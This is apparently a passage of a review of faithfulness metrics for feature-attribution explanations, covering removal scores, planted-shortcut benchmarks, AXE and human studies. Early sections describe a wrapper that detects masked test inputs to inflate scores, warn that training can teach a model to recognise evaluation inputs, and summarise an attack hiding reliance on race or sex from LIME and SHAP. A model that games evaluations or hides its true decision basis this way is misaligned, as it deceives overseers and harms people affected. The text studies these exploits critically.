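Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency, so that higher is better. If the classifier's confidence on the original text is $c$, comprehensiveness can then be at most $c$ and sufficiency at most $1-c$. A wrapper with a perfect detector reaches both limits. These are the results for film reviews:

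| Highlighting method | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, wrapped | Sufficiency, original | Sufficiency, wrapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.06 | 0.12 |

The classifier's macro F1 stayed at 92.4. Sufficiency barely changed for the three real methods because the classifier was already very confident when it saw only the highlighted words. Comprehensiveness could rise much more, and random highlighting on a wrapped model scored higher than every real method on the original model.

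The paper gives the same figures for random words on film reviews and on BoolQ, so one of those rows may be a copying error. The finding does not depend on those rows, because the score for random highlighting also rose on MultiRC, another reading test, from 0.10 to 0.75.

The detector recognised 99% of the original texts across datasets and methods, so Hsia and colleagues report that predictions and explanations stay nearly the same. This claim is most plausible for attention weights, which the classifier computes from the original text alone. LIME runs the model on many partly deleted texts, and if the detector misclassifies some of them as test cases, LIME's explanation of the wrapped model could change.

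### What a deliberate exploit shows about ordinary models

Such a detector has to be added deliberately, so the wrapper is little evidence of how large the differences between ordinary models are. It does prove that a model's behaviour on real texts puts almost no constraint on its comprehensiveness score. Two models can give the same predictions for the same highlighted reasons and score 0.18 and 0.89. Ordinary training also does little to determine how a model behaves on masked texts, so that behaviour depends largely on chance. The Wikipedia comments show that the resulting difference in scores can be large even when nobody intends it.

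The score of 0.89 is correct in a literal sense, because the wrapped model's confidence does collapse when the highlighted words are removed, even when those words are random. Hase and colleagues used the same reasoning when they insisted that the removal causes the drop. But the wrapped model's output depends on those words only in texts that nobody would submit except to compute the score. A person who reads the highlighting on a real review wants to know why the model judged that review as it did, and the wrapper changes almost nothing on real reviews.

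The exploit is most relevant to people who train a model to score well. If training rewards low confidence when highlighted words are missing, the model can learn either to rely on those words or to recognise texts with gaps. Comprehensiveness does not distinguish the two, and the second may well be easier to learn. This can happen even if the researcher does not intend to deceive anyone. Hsia and colleagues make a similar argument about benchmarks. They note that lowering error on image recognition tests required real advances in computer vision, whereas their wrapper improved its scores without improving any explanation. They conclude that comprehensiveness and sufficiency are unsuitable as benchmarks, and they also defeat EVAL-X, a set of scores designed to catch explanations that merely encode the label.

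Hsia and colleagues acknowledge that the exploit requires altered texts that look different from real ones. If a replacement rule produced natural-looking text, the detector would be less able to tell the two apart.

### Comparing methods on one model

Raw scores from different models are not comparable, but researchers still compare them. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* uses raw comprehensiveness and sufficiency to compare language models before and after removing attention layers. Two of its four authors also worked on Normalized AOPC. With LIME explanations of Llama-3 8B on BoolQ, removing one layer cut comprehensiveness from 0.384 to 0.088, but removing four cut it only to 0.342. The model's accuracy stayed at 82% throughout.

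It is hard to believe that LIME's explanations became much less faithful when one layer was removed and recovered when three more were removed. The paper reports that removing layers generally makes explanations less faithful, but acknowledges that falling confidence may explain part of the effect. The highlighted words still agreed with people's markings about as well as before, which the paper presents as a sign that explanations can stay plausible while becoming less faithful. But the rankings may have stayed about as good while the range of possible scores changed, and only the limits of that range for each model could show which interpretation is right.

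Comparing attribution methods on a single model avoids this problem, because for any one text every method faces the same limits. Crothers and colleagues accept such comparisons, and Edin and colleagues consider normalisation unnecessary for them. That is exactly right for one text, where normalisation cannot change the order of the methods. It can change the order of their averages, because it gives more weight to texts with a narrow range of possible scores. Here is an invented example:

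| | Text 1 (limits 0.1 and 0.2) | Text 2 (limits 0.1 and 0.9) | Mean AOPC | Mean Normalized AOPC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Method A | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Method B | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.375 |

This is presumably why the correlations for attribution methods in Edin and colleagues' results are high but below 1.

Hsia and colleagues' results still allow methods to be compared on one model, unless that model has been tuned to favour one of them. LIME had the highest comprehensiveness of the three real methods before the wrapping and the lowest afterwards, but the researchers trained a separate detector for each method, so the wrapped scores come from different models.

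When one method outscores another on a single model, that result still applies only to the replacement rule and metric used. HEDGE and L-Shapley swapped ranks when Ju and colleagues changed from padding to deletion on the same model. Shanklin and colleagues define disagreement between metrics in terms of two explanations of the same model's output, so holding the model fixed does not remove it. Two methods also remove different words, so one altered text may be stranger than the other. In Jain and colleagues' test on photographs, that kind of disruption made random rankings look as good as LIME's.

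## Tests of the metrics against planted evidence and against each other

Researchers can compare the scores of two explanations by holding the model fixed, but a better score doesn't show that an explanation is more faithful. To check that, they need to know why the model made its prediction, which nobody knows for an ordinary neural network. They can get around this by training a model on data in which they have planted the reason.

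### Planting a shortcut

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, inserted invented tokens into film reviews and Wikipedia comments and trained BERT and LSTM classifiers to obey them. They used three rules:

- Single token: "#0" in a text means label 0, and "#1" means label 1.
- Token in context: "#0" or "#1" decides the label only if another special token is also present.
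- Ordered pair: both tokens are present, and whichever comes first gives the label.

To make an artificial example, they copied a real text, inserted the tokens at random positions and changed the label to the one the rule required. These examples made each training set 20% larger. For the two rules that involve a pair of tokens, they also inserted single special tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone would not predict the label.

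They then checked that the models had learned the rules by testing them on texts that all contained the shortcut. The models labelled at least 99.7% of these correctly. Models of the same design trained only on the original data got 50%, which is chance, so nothing else in the texts could have produced the high accuracy.

The grade for an attribution method is its precision, the share of its top-ranked tokens that were planted. It counts one top token for the single-token rule and two for the others. These are the results on SST sentences:

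| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient, length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient, average | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Integrated gradients (zero reference) | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

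The first two methods both start from the gradient, which gives each word a list of numbers, one per dimension of its embedding, but they turn that list into a single score differently. Using the list's length as a vector finds nearly every planted token in BERT, while averaging the numbers finds fewer than half. Integrated gradients does well on the LSTM and badly on BERT, so a method that passes on one model may fail on another.

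LIME's precision also depends on which token it uses to replace words. For the token-in-context rule with BERT, precision was 0.88 with the unknown-word token and 0.62 with the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suspect the gap arose because their training on the task used the unknown-word token but never the mask token.

### Making the original evidence useless

Planting a feature in the data is a weak test of an attribution method if the model can ignore that feature. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) makes this objection to an earlier image benchmark, proposed in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019). If both the background and an added object predict the label, a model may use only the background, and an attribution that leaves out the object would then be correct.

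Zhou and colleagues therefore first weaken the original evidence by keeping each label with probability $r$ and flipping it otherwise. They then change the input to match the new label. A classifier that ignores the planted feature has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. At $r = 0.5$ that is 50%, so a model that reaches 95% must be using the planted feature.

For text, they gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. An LSTM with an attention layer reached over 97% accuracy. Many researchers had read attention weights as an explanation, but only 8.6% of the model's attention fell on these articles, slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words. Models that first select some words and then classify from those alone did much better, and most selected the articles almost perfectly.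 But when only half of each review contained informative articles, some of these models also selected the uninformative ones.

In the image tests, none of five heatmap methods consistently put all its weight on the planted region. SHAP did best, with 69% of its weight on regions that covered 40% of the image. The methods often found a watermark when it was present but did worse when its absence indicated the label. Removal metrics have a similar limitation, because they can only delete words that are present.

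### Would a removal metric give the same ranking?

Both experiments grade attributions against the planted evidence, but neither compares those grades with AOPC or comprehensiveness. The closest evidence for text comes from Zhou and Shah, who ran a check with planted words and sentences. Rankings optimised for comprehensiveness and sufficiency did well in that check but were not generally better than LIME. High removal scores were therefore associated with success on planted evidence, but not closely enough to distinguish between good methods.

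Comparing different papers suggests a larger disagreement. The plain gradient beat only a random ranking in Zhou and Shah's comprehensiveness results, while gradient length was the best method for BERT in the shortcut test. This is weak evidence, because the models and data differed, and the way of reducing the gradient to one number may have differed too. A real difference is plausible, though, because the length of a gradient is never negative and so can't distinguish a word that supports the prediction from one that opposes it. This doesn't matter when the task is to find a planted token, but in an ordinary review, removing an opposing word raises the model's confidence and lowers the removal score.

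The design of the planted data would also affect a removal score. Suppose a planted token gives one of Bastings and colleagues' classifiers 99% confidence that a review is positive. Deleting the token leaves an ordinary review, and because the planted labels are random, about half of these reviews are positive anyway. If confidence in the positive label falls to 97% for those and to 3% for the rest, a perfect explanation gets an average drop of only 0.49. This problem doesn't arise in Zhou and colleagues' beer reviews, where the remaining words are unrelated to the label.

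Some real shortcuts resemble the planted ones. Bastings and colleagues mention sentiment classifiers that largely ignore a review once they find "7 / 10" in it, and toxicity classifiers that over-react to words for social groups. But most reviews spread their evidence over many words, some of which repeat or contradict each other. A planted token has no synonym elsewhere in the text, so tests that use one lack the redundancy that causes problems for removal metrics. Failure on planted tokens would count heavily against a metric, but success wouldn't guarantee that it works on ordinary reviews. *AttributionLab* (2023), which makes both the data and the networks synthetic, reasonably defends its "primitive" settings as a controlled laboratory for testing methods before deployment.

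### A hidden reason in tabular data

In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested two metrics related to removal on tabular data about people, using models whose reason for deciding was known. They reused an attack that Slack and colleagues published in 2019. The attacked model decides by sex or race on real records but by a harmless "foil" feature on the artificial records that LIME or SHAP generates, so the explanation names the foil. Hsia and colleagues' wrapper works similarly, but it targets the metrics rather than the explanations.

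The two metrics add random noise to features instead of deleting them. PGI (prediction gap on important features) changes the top-ranked features and should be high, while PGU changes the lowest-ranked features and should be low. For each attacked model, Rawal and colleagues compared true explanations, which named the protected feature, with false ones, which named a foil. Across ten combinations of dataset and attack, the true explanation did not score better on PGI in three cases and on PGU in seven. On German credit data with the attack on LIME, for example, the true explanation had a PGI of 0.032 and the false one had 0.148.

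Their own metric, AXE, preferred the true explanation in all ten. It never runs the model on an altered record:

1. Take the top $n$ features that the explanation names for a record.
2. Find the $k$ records in the dataset that are closest to it on those features alone.
3. Predict the model's output for the record from its outputs for those neighbours.
4. Repeat for every record, and report how often the prediction is right.

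Suppose a model answers "yes" whenever feature 1 is positive, and feature 2 is unrelated to feature 1. Nearly all of a record's neighbours on feature 1 get the same answer as the record, so an explanation that names feature 1 scores about 1. Only about half of its neighbours on feature 2 get the same answer, so an explanation that names feature 2 scores about 0.5.

Rawal and colleagues derive AXE from three principles. A metric shouldn't always favour the same explanation for different records (local contextualization) or for different models (model relativism). Its score for an explanation of a real record also shouldn't change when the model changes only on out-of-distribution inputs (on-manifold evaluation). PGI and PGU violate the third principle, as do AOPC and log-odds.

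They argue that comparison with a "ground truth" breaks the other two. They mainly object to treating a linear model's weights as the correct explanation for every record. If a metric checks only the order and signs of the attributions, weights of 0.99 and 0.01 give the same grades as weights of 0.99 and 0.98, although the first model almost ignores its second feature. This is a good objection to crude comparisons, but it doesn't apply to planted shortcuts, because Bastings and colleagues confirmed that each model had learned the rule, and the correct answer is the position of particular tokens in a particular text.

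AXE avoids unfamiliar inputs, but it measures whether a feature predicts the model's output, and a feature can do that without the model using it. In the crime data, features that the attacked models ignored scored up to 0.793. Across all the datasets, the foils scored between 0.68 and 0.77 and the protected feature scored at least 0.955, a gap large enough for AXE to tell them apart. A foil that closely tracked race would be much harder to distinguish from it.

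Suppose a lender's model uses only income, and in the lender's records postcode tracks income perfectly. AXE gives the same score to an explanation that names income and one that names postcode. It would also give those scores to a second model that used only postcode, since the two models agree on every record. This conflicts with model relativism as the follow-up states it. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, consider sets of models that make similar predictions, and say that a metric should favour different explanations when the internal mechanisms differ. AXE can't do this when the predictions are identical, because those predictions are all it uses from the model. (The follow-up reports the same ten results, so it is not a second test.)

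Changing income while leaving postcode alone would distinguish the two models, but no real record looks like that. When features are strongly correlated, a metric that avoids unfamiliar inputs cannot show which feature the model uses. AXE avoids them and so has this limitation. It would also be hard to apply to text, because it needs records with the same columns, and two reviews may share hardly any words.

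### Real explanations against random ones

A weaker test needs no planted reason. If a metric measures faithfulness, it should usually prefer an explanation computed from the model to one made of random numbers. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, call this property diagnosticity. For a metric $F$ and two explanations of which $u$ is more faithful than $v$,

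$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

where $u \succ_F v$ means that the metric scores $u$ as more faithful. Since nobody can be certain which explanation is more faithful, they settle for pairs in which one very probably is. They show that if the chance of a wrong pair is below $\varepsilon$, the error in diagnosticity is below $\varepsilon$ too. In each pair, one explanation comes from LIME, leave-one-out or a gradient method, and the other gives every word a random score between 0 and 1. They built 8,000 pairs for each combination of model and dataset, using film reviews and news. These are the averages over three datasets:

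| Metric | BERT | CNN (an older network) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| Monotonicity (does confidence rise as words return?) | 73.3% | 74.9% |
| Share of words removed before the label changes | 67.6% | 64.0% |
| Correlation with the effects of single deletions | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Does removing the top word change the label? | 8.1% | 10.5% |

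Guessing would give 50% if there were no ties. The bottom row is low because removing one word rarely changes the label, so most pairs tie, and a tie counts as a failure. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also needed only five model runs per text, while monotonicity needed an average of 87.

The result is respectable, but comprehensiveness still scored random numbers at least as high as the explanation in almost a quarter of the pairs. Some of those failures may be due to the attribution methods, because two of the six versions that Chan and colleagues used average over embedding dimensions, and averaging did badly for BERT in the shortcut test. Even a perfect metric would sometimes rank such an explanation below a lucky random one. Ranking LIME above noise is also much easier than choosing between LIME and integrated gradients, which is what researchers usually want a metric to do.

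The figures also depend on the details of the test. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) ran it with rescaled versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency and found average diagnosticities of only 0.394 and 0.349. Its proposed new versions reached 0.529 and 0.462. Ties may explain the values below one half, but the results still give these metrics little support. Results for monotonicity are just as inconsistent. It did almost as well as sufficiency in Chan and colleagues' test, but Zhou and Shah found that a random ranking scored best on a metric of this kind.

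*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) uses a stronger comparison than random explanations. It edits models to establish which of two explanations is faithful, but the explanations are written in sentences rather than given as word scores.

### Explanations with the wrong sign

An attribution can highlight an influential word but give the wrong direction for its effect. Suppose a classifier labels a restaurant review negative, and the review mentions "good service" and "horrible garbage". An explanation that gives "good" a large positive weight presents the word as a reason for the negative label, when it probably counted against that label.

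Liu and colleagues test for such errors by removing the word or image region with the largest weight, positive or negative, and checking whether confidence in the original prediction rises or falls. They count a violation if confidence rises when the weight is positive or falls when it is negative. Integrated gradients had violations in 4% of cases on one model that answers questions about images and 23% on a text model.

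Other metrics mostly did not detect these errors. Liu and colleagues took another model that answers questions about images and compared groups of explanations with violation rates from 0 to 1. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness hardly changed between the groups. On two such models, raw attention weights had violations in about 40% of cases but did well on sufficiency. Liu and colleagues suggest that the other metrics test so many features at once that an error in the top one is averaged out.

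They blame attention's failures largely on its weights, which are never negative and so can't mark a word as opposing the prediction. Their results suggest that this explains only some of the failures. On Yelp reviews, raw attention had a violation rate of 31%. Multiplying it by the gradient, which can be negative, cut the rate to 2%. But multiplying it by the gradient's *absolute* value, which leaves no weight negative, still cut the rate to 15%, evidently by choosing a better top word.

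The test is itself a removal test with a cut-off of one word, so leave-one-out passes it automatically. It can catch a specific error that averages hide, but it can't independently establish that removal metrics measure faithfulness.

### Reliability and disagreement

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed a test from psychology, where researchers check whether different examiners rank the same candidates alike. Here the images are the examiners and the attribution methods are the candidates. Krippendorff's alpha summarises the agreement:

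$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the images' rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if a metric ranks the methods in the same order on every image, and about 0 if the orders are random. Tomsett and colleagues found significant inconsistencies, according to *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023), which tries to raise alpha by changing how the classifier is trained.

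A low alpha means that results on past images don't predict which method will score best on the next one. This variation may be noise, or it may be accurate, if different methods really do explain different images better.

A second test measures whether images that score high under one attribution method also score high under the others. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Lörcher and Huber, 2024) adapts both tests and treats reliability as necessary but not sufficient for a valid metric. For AOPC, however, strong agreement on the second test could be a bad sign, because the range of possible scores varies between inputs as well as between models. Some images may score high under every method only because the classifier's confidence in them drops easily.

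Rankings of explanation methods often reverse from one metric to another. Chan and colleagues compared four methods on a sentence that a classifier had labeled positive, "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". Leave-one-out ranked first and LIME last on sufficiency, but the two swapped places when the metric was the share of words removed before the label changed. On tabular data, Rawal and colleagues report significant disagreement among metrics that compare explanations with a linear model's weights. They cite *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (Barr and colleagues, 2023) as an earlier report of such disagreement.

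A reversal on one sentence could be an accident. The most useful data for ruling out accidents come from images. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, applied nine metrics to explanations of two classifiers on three datasets, with at least 1,000 images in each. They wanted to know whether image generators improve integrated gradients, and concluded that reference images of random noise work as well or better. These are some of their averages:

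| Explanation | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Monotonicity correlation (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients, 16 noise images | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.358 |
| Integrated gradients, 16 paths from one noise image | 0.099 | 0.417 | 0.230 |
| Input multiplied by gradient | 0.199 | 0.293 | 0.375 |
| Gradient with signs | 0.254 | 0.244 | 0.252 |
| Gradient without signs | 0.280 | 0.346 | 0.252 |

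Input multiplied by gradient ranks eighth on deletion and first on monotonicity correlation among the 13 versions that Kavak and Wachinger ran on both classifiers. Across the averages for all 13, the rank correlation is 0.78 between deletion and insertion, but only 0.08 between deletion and monotonicity correlation. Dropping the signs from the gradient makes deletion worse, makes insertion better and leaves monotonicity correlation unchanged to four decimal places, so monotonicity correlation apparently doesn't depend on the signs. The method in the top row ranks first or second on all nine metrics, so the disagreement doesn't affect every choice.

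Kavak and Wachinger also tested whether the differences between pairs of methods were statistically significant, which helps to separate noise from disagreement about what to measure. In one comparison, they tested integrated gradients with a single noise image against a version that followed a generator's path. The noise-image version scored significantly better on insertion in all six combinations of dataset and classifier. On monotonicity correlation, the generator version scored significantly better in four of the six, and the noise-image version in none. In those four, the two metrics ranked the versions in opposite orders on the same images and the same classifier, which is very unlikely to be due to sampling noise. The replacement rule doesn't explain it either, because both metrics fill removed pixels with the same average colour.

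The more likely reason for the disagreement is that the metrics test different claims, as Shanklin and colleagues argue. Insertion gives an explanation a higher score when it ranks the most effective pixels first, whereas monotonicity correlation gives a higher score when larger attributions go with larger changes in the output. Averaging over more images would reduce the noise in both scores, but it wouldn't show which property an explanation should have.

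## Studies with people: do higher scores mean more useful explanations?

The properties an explanation should have depend partly on what people use it for. Researchers have studied this by asking people to rate explanations, guess a model's output, or do a job with the help of an explanation. Ratings mostly measure plausibility. The other two methods measure how well people perform, so they can show whether an explanation is useful, but only for the task the researchers chose.

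### Ratings

For *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) had 24 people in India rate about 21,100 explanations of image classifiers, covering 1,000 images and 20 explanation methods. Five people rated each explanation on five-point scales. In one question, they judged whether the explanation matched how they would have explained the predicted class.

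For the heatmap methods, the researchers also computed a faithfulness score that combines variants of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They repeated the calculation with four replacement rules, including ROAD, which tries to leave fewer visible traces of the removal. The table gives the correlations with the raters' answers to that question, along with two other properties of the heatmaps:

| Automatic score | Pearson correlation | Spearman (rank) correlation |
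| --- | --- | --- |
| Faithfulness, ROAD | 0.029 | −0.047 |
| Faithfulness, black patches | 0.111 | 0.077 |
| Faithfulness, uniform noise | 0.037 | −0.036 |
| Faithfulness, Gaussian noise | 0.036 | −0.032 |
| Instability when the image gets slight uniform noise | −0.262 | −0.326 |
| Sparseness (weight concentrated on few pixels) | −0.137 | −0.134 |

The highest faithfulness correlation is 0.111, so faithfulness accounts for at most about 1% of the variation in ratings. Instability predicts the ratings better than any version of faithfulness does.

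Careless raters are an unlikely cause, because a typical rater's answers had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the most common answer. (That figure is somewhat inflated, since each rater's own answer counts towards the most common one.) Noise in the faithfulness scores could matter more. If two measurements have reliabilities $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$, the correlation one observes between them is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_x\,\rho_y}$$

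If the ratings had a reliability of 0.8 and the faithfulness scores had a reliability of 0.2, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.2. The coefficients also pool several classifiers, each with a different range of possible removal scores. Low reliability and pooling could both hide a relationship, but they would have to be severe problems to reduce a strong correlation to 0.03.

The simplest explanation is that the raters judged whether a heatmap looked sensible, not whether it was faithful, because they could not see what the classifier did. Kazmierczak and colleagues give the same explanation and conclude that human ratings and faithfulness scores cover different aspects of quality. They cite a 2021 paper by Biessmann and Refiano, who state in the title that quality metrics with and without humans in the loop "are not correlated".

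Optimising for approval can distort explanations. Kazmierczak and colleagues trained a network to predict people's ratings and used it to steer RISE, a method that builds heatmaps by masking random parts of an image. When they optimised only for predicted approval, the heatmaps began to mark invented areas of interest and leave out others.

Ratings of explanations for other kinds of data are less informative about removal metrics. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of 1,050 explanations of a model that estimates the chance of a football shot becoming a goal, and kept the answers of 149 of their 175 participants. They used a classifier to identify the explanations people disliked from each explanation's attributions and its faithfulness and stability scores. It ranked a liked explanation above a disliked one 64% of the time, compared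 with 50% for guessing. This suggests that automatic scores are at best a modest help in predicting approval, though the result does not isolate the contribution of faithfulness.

*CafGa* (2025) presents a tool for explaining language models in which people group words into larger units before the program scores them. In a small user study, people preferred explanations built from human groupings to automatic ones. The tool also displays deletion and insertion scores so that users can check their groupings against the model. According to the paper, this check is partly circular because the explanations also come from perturbing the text.

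### Trust when people see a faithfulness score

Raters might do better if they knew how faithful each explanation was. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* with 22 computer science students and 22 doctors. Participants looked at images of butterflies and chest X-rays, each with a heatmap and an "F-score" for faithfulness, and rated whether they would recommend the model from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). The researchers invented the models, heatmaps and scores so that they could separately vary whether the F-score was very high or very low and whether the heatmap marked a medically or biologically sensible area.

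On the X-rays, the doctors relied mostly on the heatmap. Highlighting a sensible area raised their recommendation by 1.81 points when the F-score was high and by 1.11 when it was low. A high F-score raised it by 0.82 points when the area was sensible and by 0.11 when it was not, and neither of these two increases was statistically significant. One doctor described the heatmap as "more important than any F value stats".

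Han and colleagues conclude that experts base their trust on agreement with what they know, while laypeople base theirs on faithfulness. The evidence for experts is much stronger. For laypeople, only one of four comparisons showed a significant effect of the F-score, and the students looking at X-rays hardly responded to it. (The paper gives its significance threshold as 0.0001, but its own formula, 0.05 divided by 36 tests, gives 0.0014, which is the figure that its starred results fit.)

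The doctors' response to low F-scores is worrying. A heatmap with an F-score of 0.05 gives almost no information about the model, so its marking the right part of the lung is no reason to trust the model. There is little reason to expect that printing an AOPC score beside an explanation would work better, even though AOPC is a removal metric and the F-score is not.

### Guessing a text classifier's label

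Nguyen's 2018 paper, which adapted AOPC to text, also included a crowdsourcing experiment. The experiment's results correlated moderately with the word-deletion scores, and Nguyen found that other factors affected people's judgements.

Chen and colleagues borrowed Nguyen's guessing task to test HEDGE. They used 100 IMDB film reviews and recruited nine annotators through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The annotators saw each review with the top-ranked words or phrases from different explanation methods, and guessed whether the classifier had answered "positive" or "negative", or said they couldn't tell. The study didn't test how well they guessed without an explanation.

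Seven methods appear both in this test and in the paper's automatic scores for the same LSTM classifier:

| Method | AOPC (higher is better) | Log-odds (lower is better) | Guesses that matched the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HEDGE | 0.783 | −1.873 | 0.89 |
| LIME | 0.764 | −1.810 | 0.85 |
| SampleShapley | 0.757 | −1.597 | 0.78 |
| L-Shapley | 0.637 | −1.463 | 0.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.630 | −1.409 | 0.82 |
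| C-Shapley | 0.629 | −1.427 | 0.73 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.542 | −1.261 | 0.56 |

The paper does not report the correlation between these columns, but its published figures give a rank correlation with people's guesses of 0.89 for AOPC and 0.79 for log-odds. Only 31 of the 5,040 possible orders of seven methods would agree with the human order as well as AOPC does, so AOPC's agreement is unlikely to be luck. This is the most favourable result for removal metrics in this section.

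This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people can guess a sentiment label without learning anything about the model. The LSTM labelled 87% of the reviews correctly. If an "explanation" ignored the LSTM and just quoted the reviewer's clearest statement of opinion, people would guess the review's true sentiment almost every time, and so would match the LSTM on about 87% of the reviews. That would beat every method in the table except HEDGE. A method with access to the predicted label could do better still by showing a positive word whenever the label was "positive", without showing anything about how the model reached that label.

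So an explanation scores well on the guessing task if it highlights plausible words. On film reviews, highlighting many of the same words probably also raises AOPC, but the two scores might stop agreeing for a classifier that relied on something odd, such as a director's name.

The annotators also saw different features from those used to compute the metrics. AOPC was computed by removing the top 20% of single words, while the annotators saw only the highest-scoring features, which for HEDGE could be phrases of up to five words. "Not a bad" is easier to interpret than "bad", so some of HEDGE's lead may come from the longer excerpt. Leave-one-out, which identifies individually decisive words, ranked third with people but fifth on AOPC and sixth on log-odds. This might be because the human test resembled AOPC with a very small cut-off, where Chen and colleagues had noticed that leave-one-out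 does well.

Chen and colleagues also showed people HEDGE's explanations of three models. People's guesses matched the LSTM's predictions in 89% of cases, those of a convolutional network (CNN) in 84% and BERT's in 75%. HEDGE's AOPC on IMDB falls in the same order, from 0.783 to 0.719 to 0.411, but with only three models, two unrelated rankings would agree one time in six. Because BERT was the most accurate model but its predictions were the hardest to guess, Chen and colleagues suggest a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

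Hase and Bansal ran a stricter test in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). They measured how well people predicted a model's behaviour on text and tables before and after seeing explanations. Few of the five kinds of explanation clearly helped. LIME helped people predict a model's output on tables, but the researchers found no comparably clear benefit on text. People's ratings of the explanations didn't predict how much the explanations helped them.

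### Learning to predict an image classifier

Early results with images were discouraging. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) reports an experiment in which 50 people used heatmaps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to a network. They were right 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and were about as likely to feel very confident when wrong as when right. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues found that heatmaps helped people notice some features a network was sensitive to, but gave them very limited help in predicting its output for new images.

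Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, went further by comparing usefulness with deletion scores directly. They recruited 1,150 people and used three tasks:

- **Huskies and wolves.** The classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. The heatmaps could reveal this bias.
- **Leaves.** The classifier distinguished two plant families whose leaves cannot be told apart by shape, so people had to discover which details it used.
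- **Foxes.** The classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and half of the images shown were ones it had got wrong.

Each person went through three rounds. In each round, they studied five images with the model's answers and, depending on their group, a heatmap for each image. Then they guessed the model's answers for seven new images without heatmaps. Hiding the heatmaps avoids the problem with HEDGE's test, because a heatmap that only gives away the label of one image doesn't help people guess the model's answer for another. There were groups for six attribution methods, a group with no explanations, and a group whose heatmaps marked visually striking areas regardless of the model.

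Colin and colleagues define usefulness as people's accuracy with explanations divided by their accuracy without any:

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P(\text{guess} = \text{model's answer, after } K \text{ examples with explanations})}{P(\text{guess} = \text{model's answer, after } K \text{ examples without})}$$

They then combine the three rounds into one score. A score of 1 means that the explanations made no difference.

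| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Input multiplied by gradient | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Striking areas, ignoring the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

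Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with the huskies, while plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped significantly with the leaves. None of the methods helped with the foxes.

Deletion scores did not predict these results well. They showed no pattern that could explain the failure on the fox task, and on the other two tasks, the least useful methods had some of the best deletion scores. Colin and colleagues describe the relationship as weak and possibly negative, and suggest that focusing on faithfulness may make explanations less useful.

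That last step goes beyond the data. Six methods are too few to establish a negative relationship, and the study did not test what happens when an explanation is made more faithful. But the table does show that no single ranking of methods could match their usefulness on both huskies and leaves. The rank correlation between usefulness on the two tasks, calculated from the published scores, is about −0.1, and the plain gradient ties for last place on one task and for first on the other.

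### Complexity and "what" information

Colin and colleagues looked for better predictors of usefulness, including the complexity of the heatmap, which they estimated by how much JPEG could compress it. A heatmap with a few smooth patches compresses more than one with scattered specks. On huskies, simpler heatmaps were strongly associated with greater usefulness, and the simplest method was also the most useful. On leaves, the result was inconclusive. On foxes, the heatmaps weren't useful to people, so this relationship couldn't be tested.

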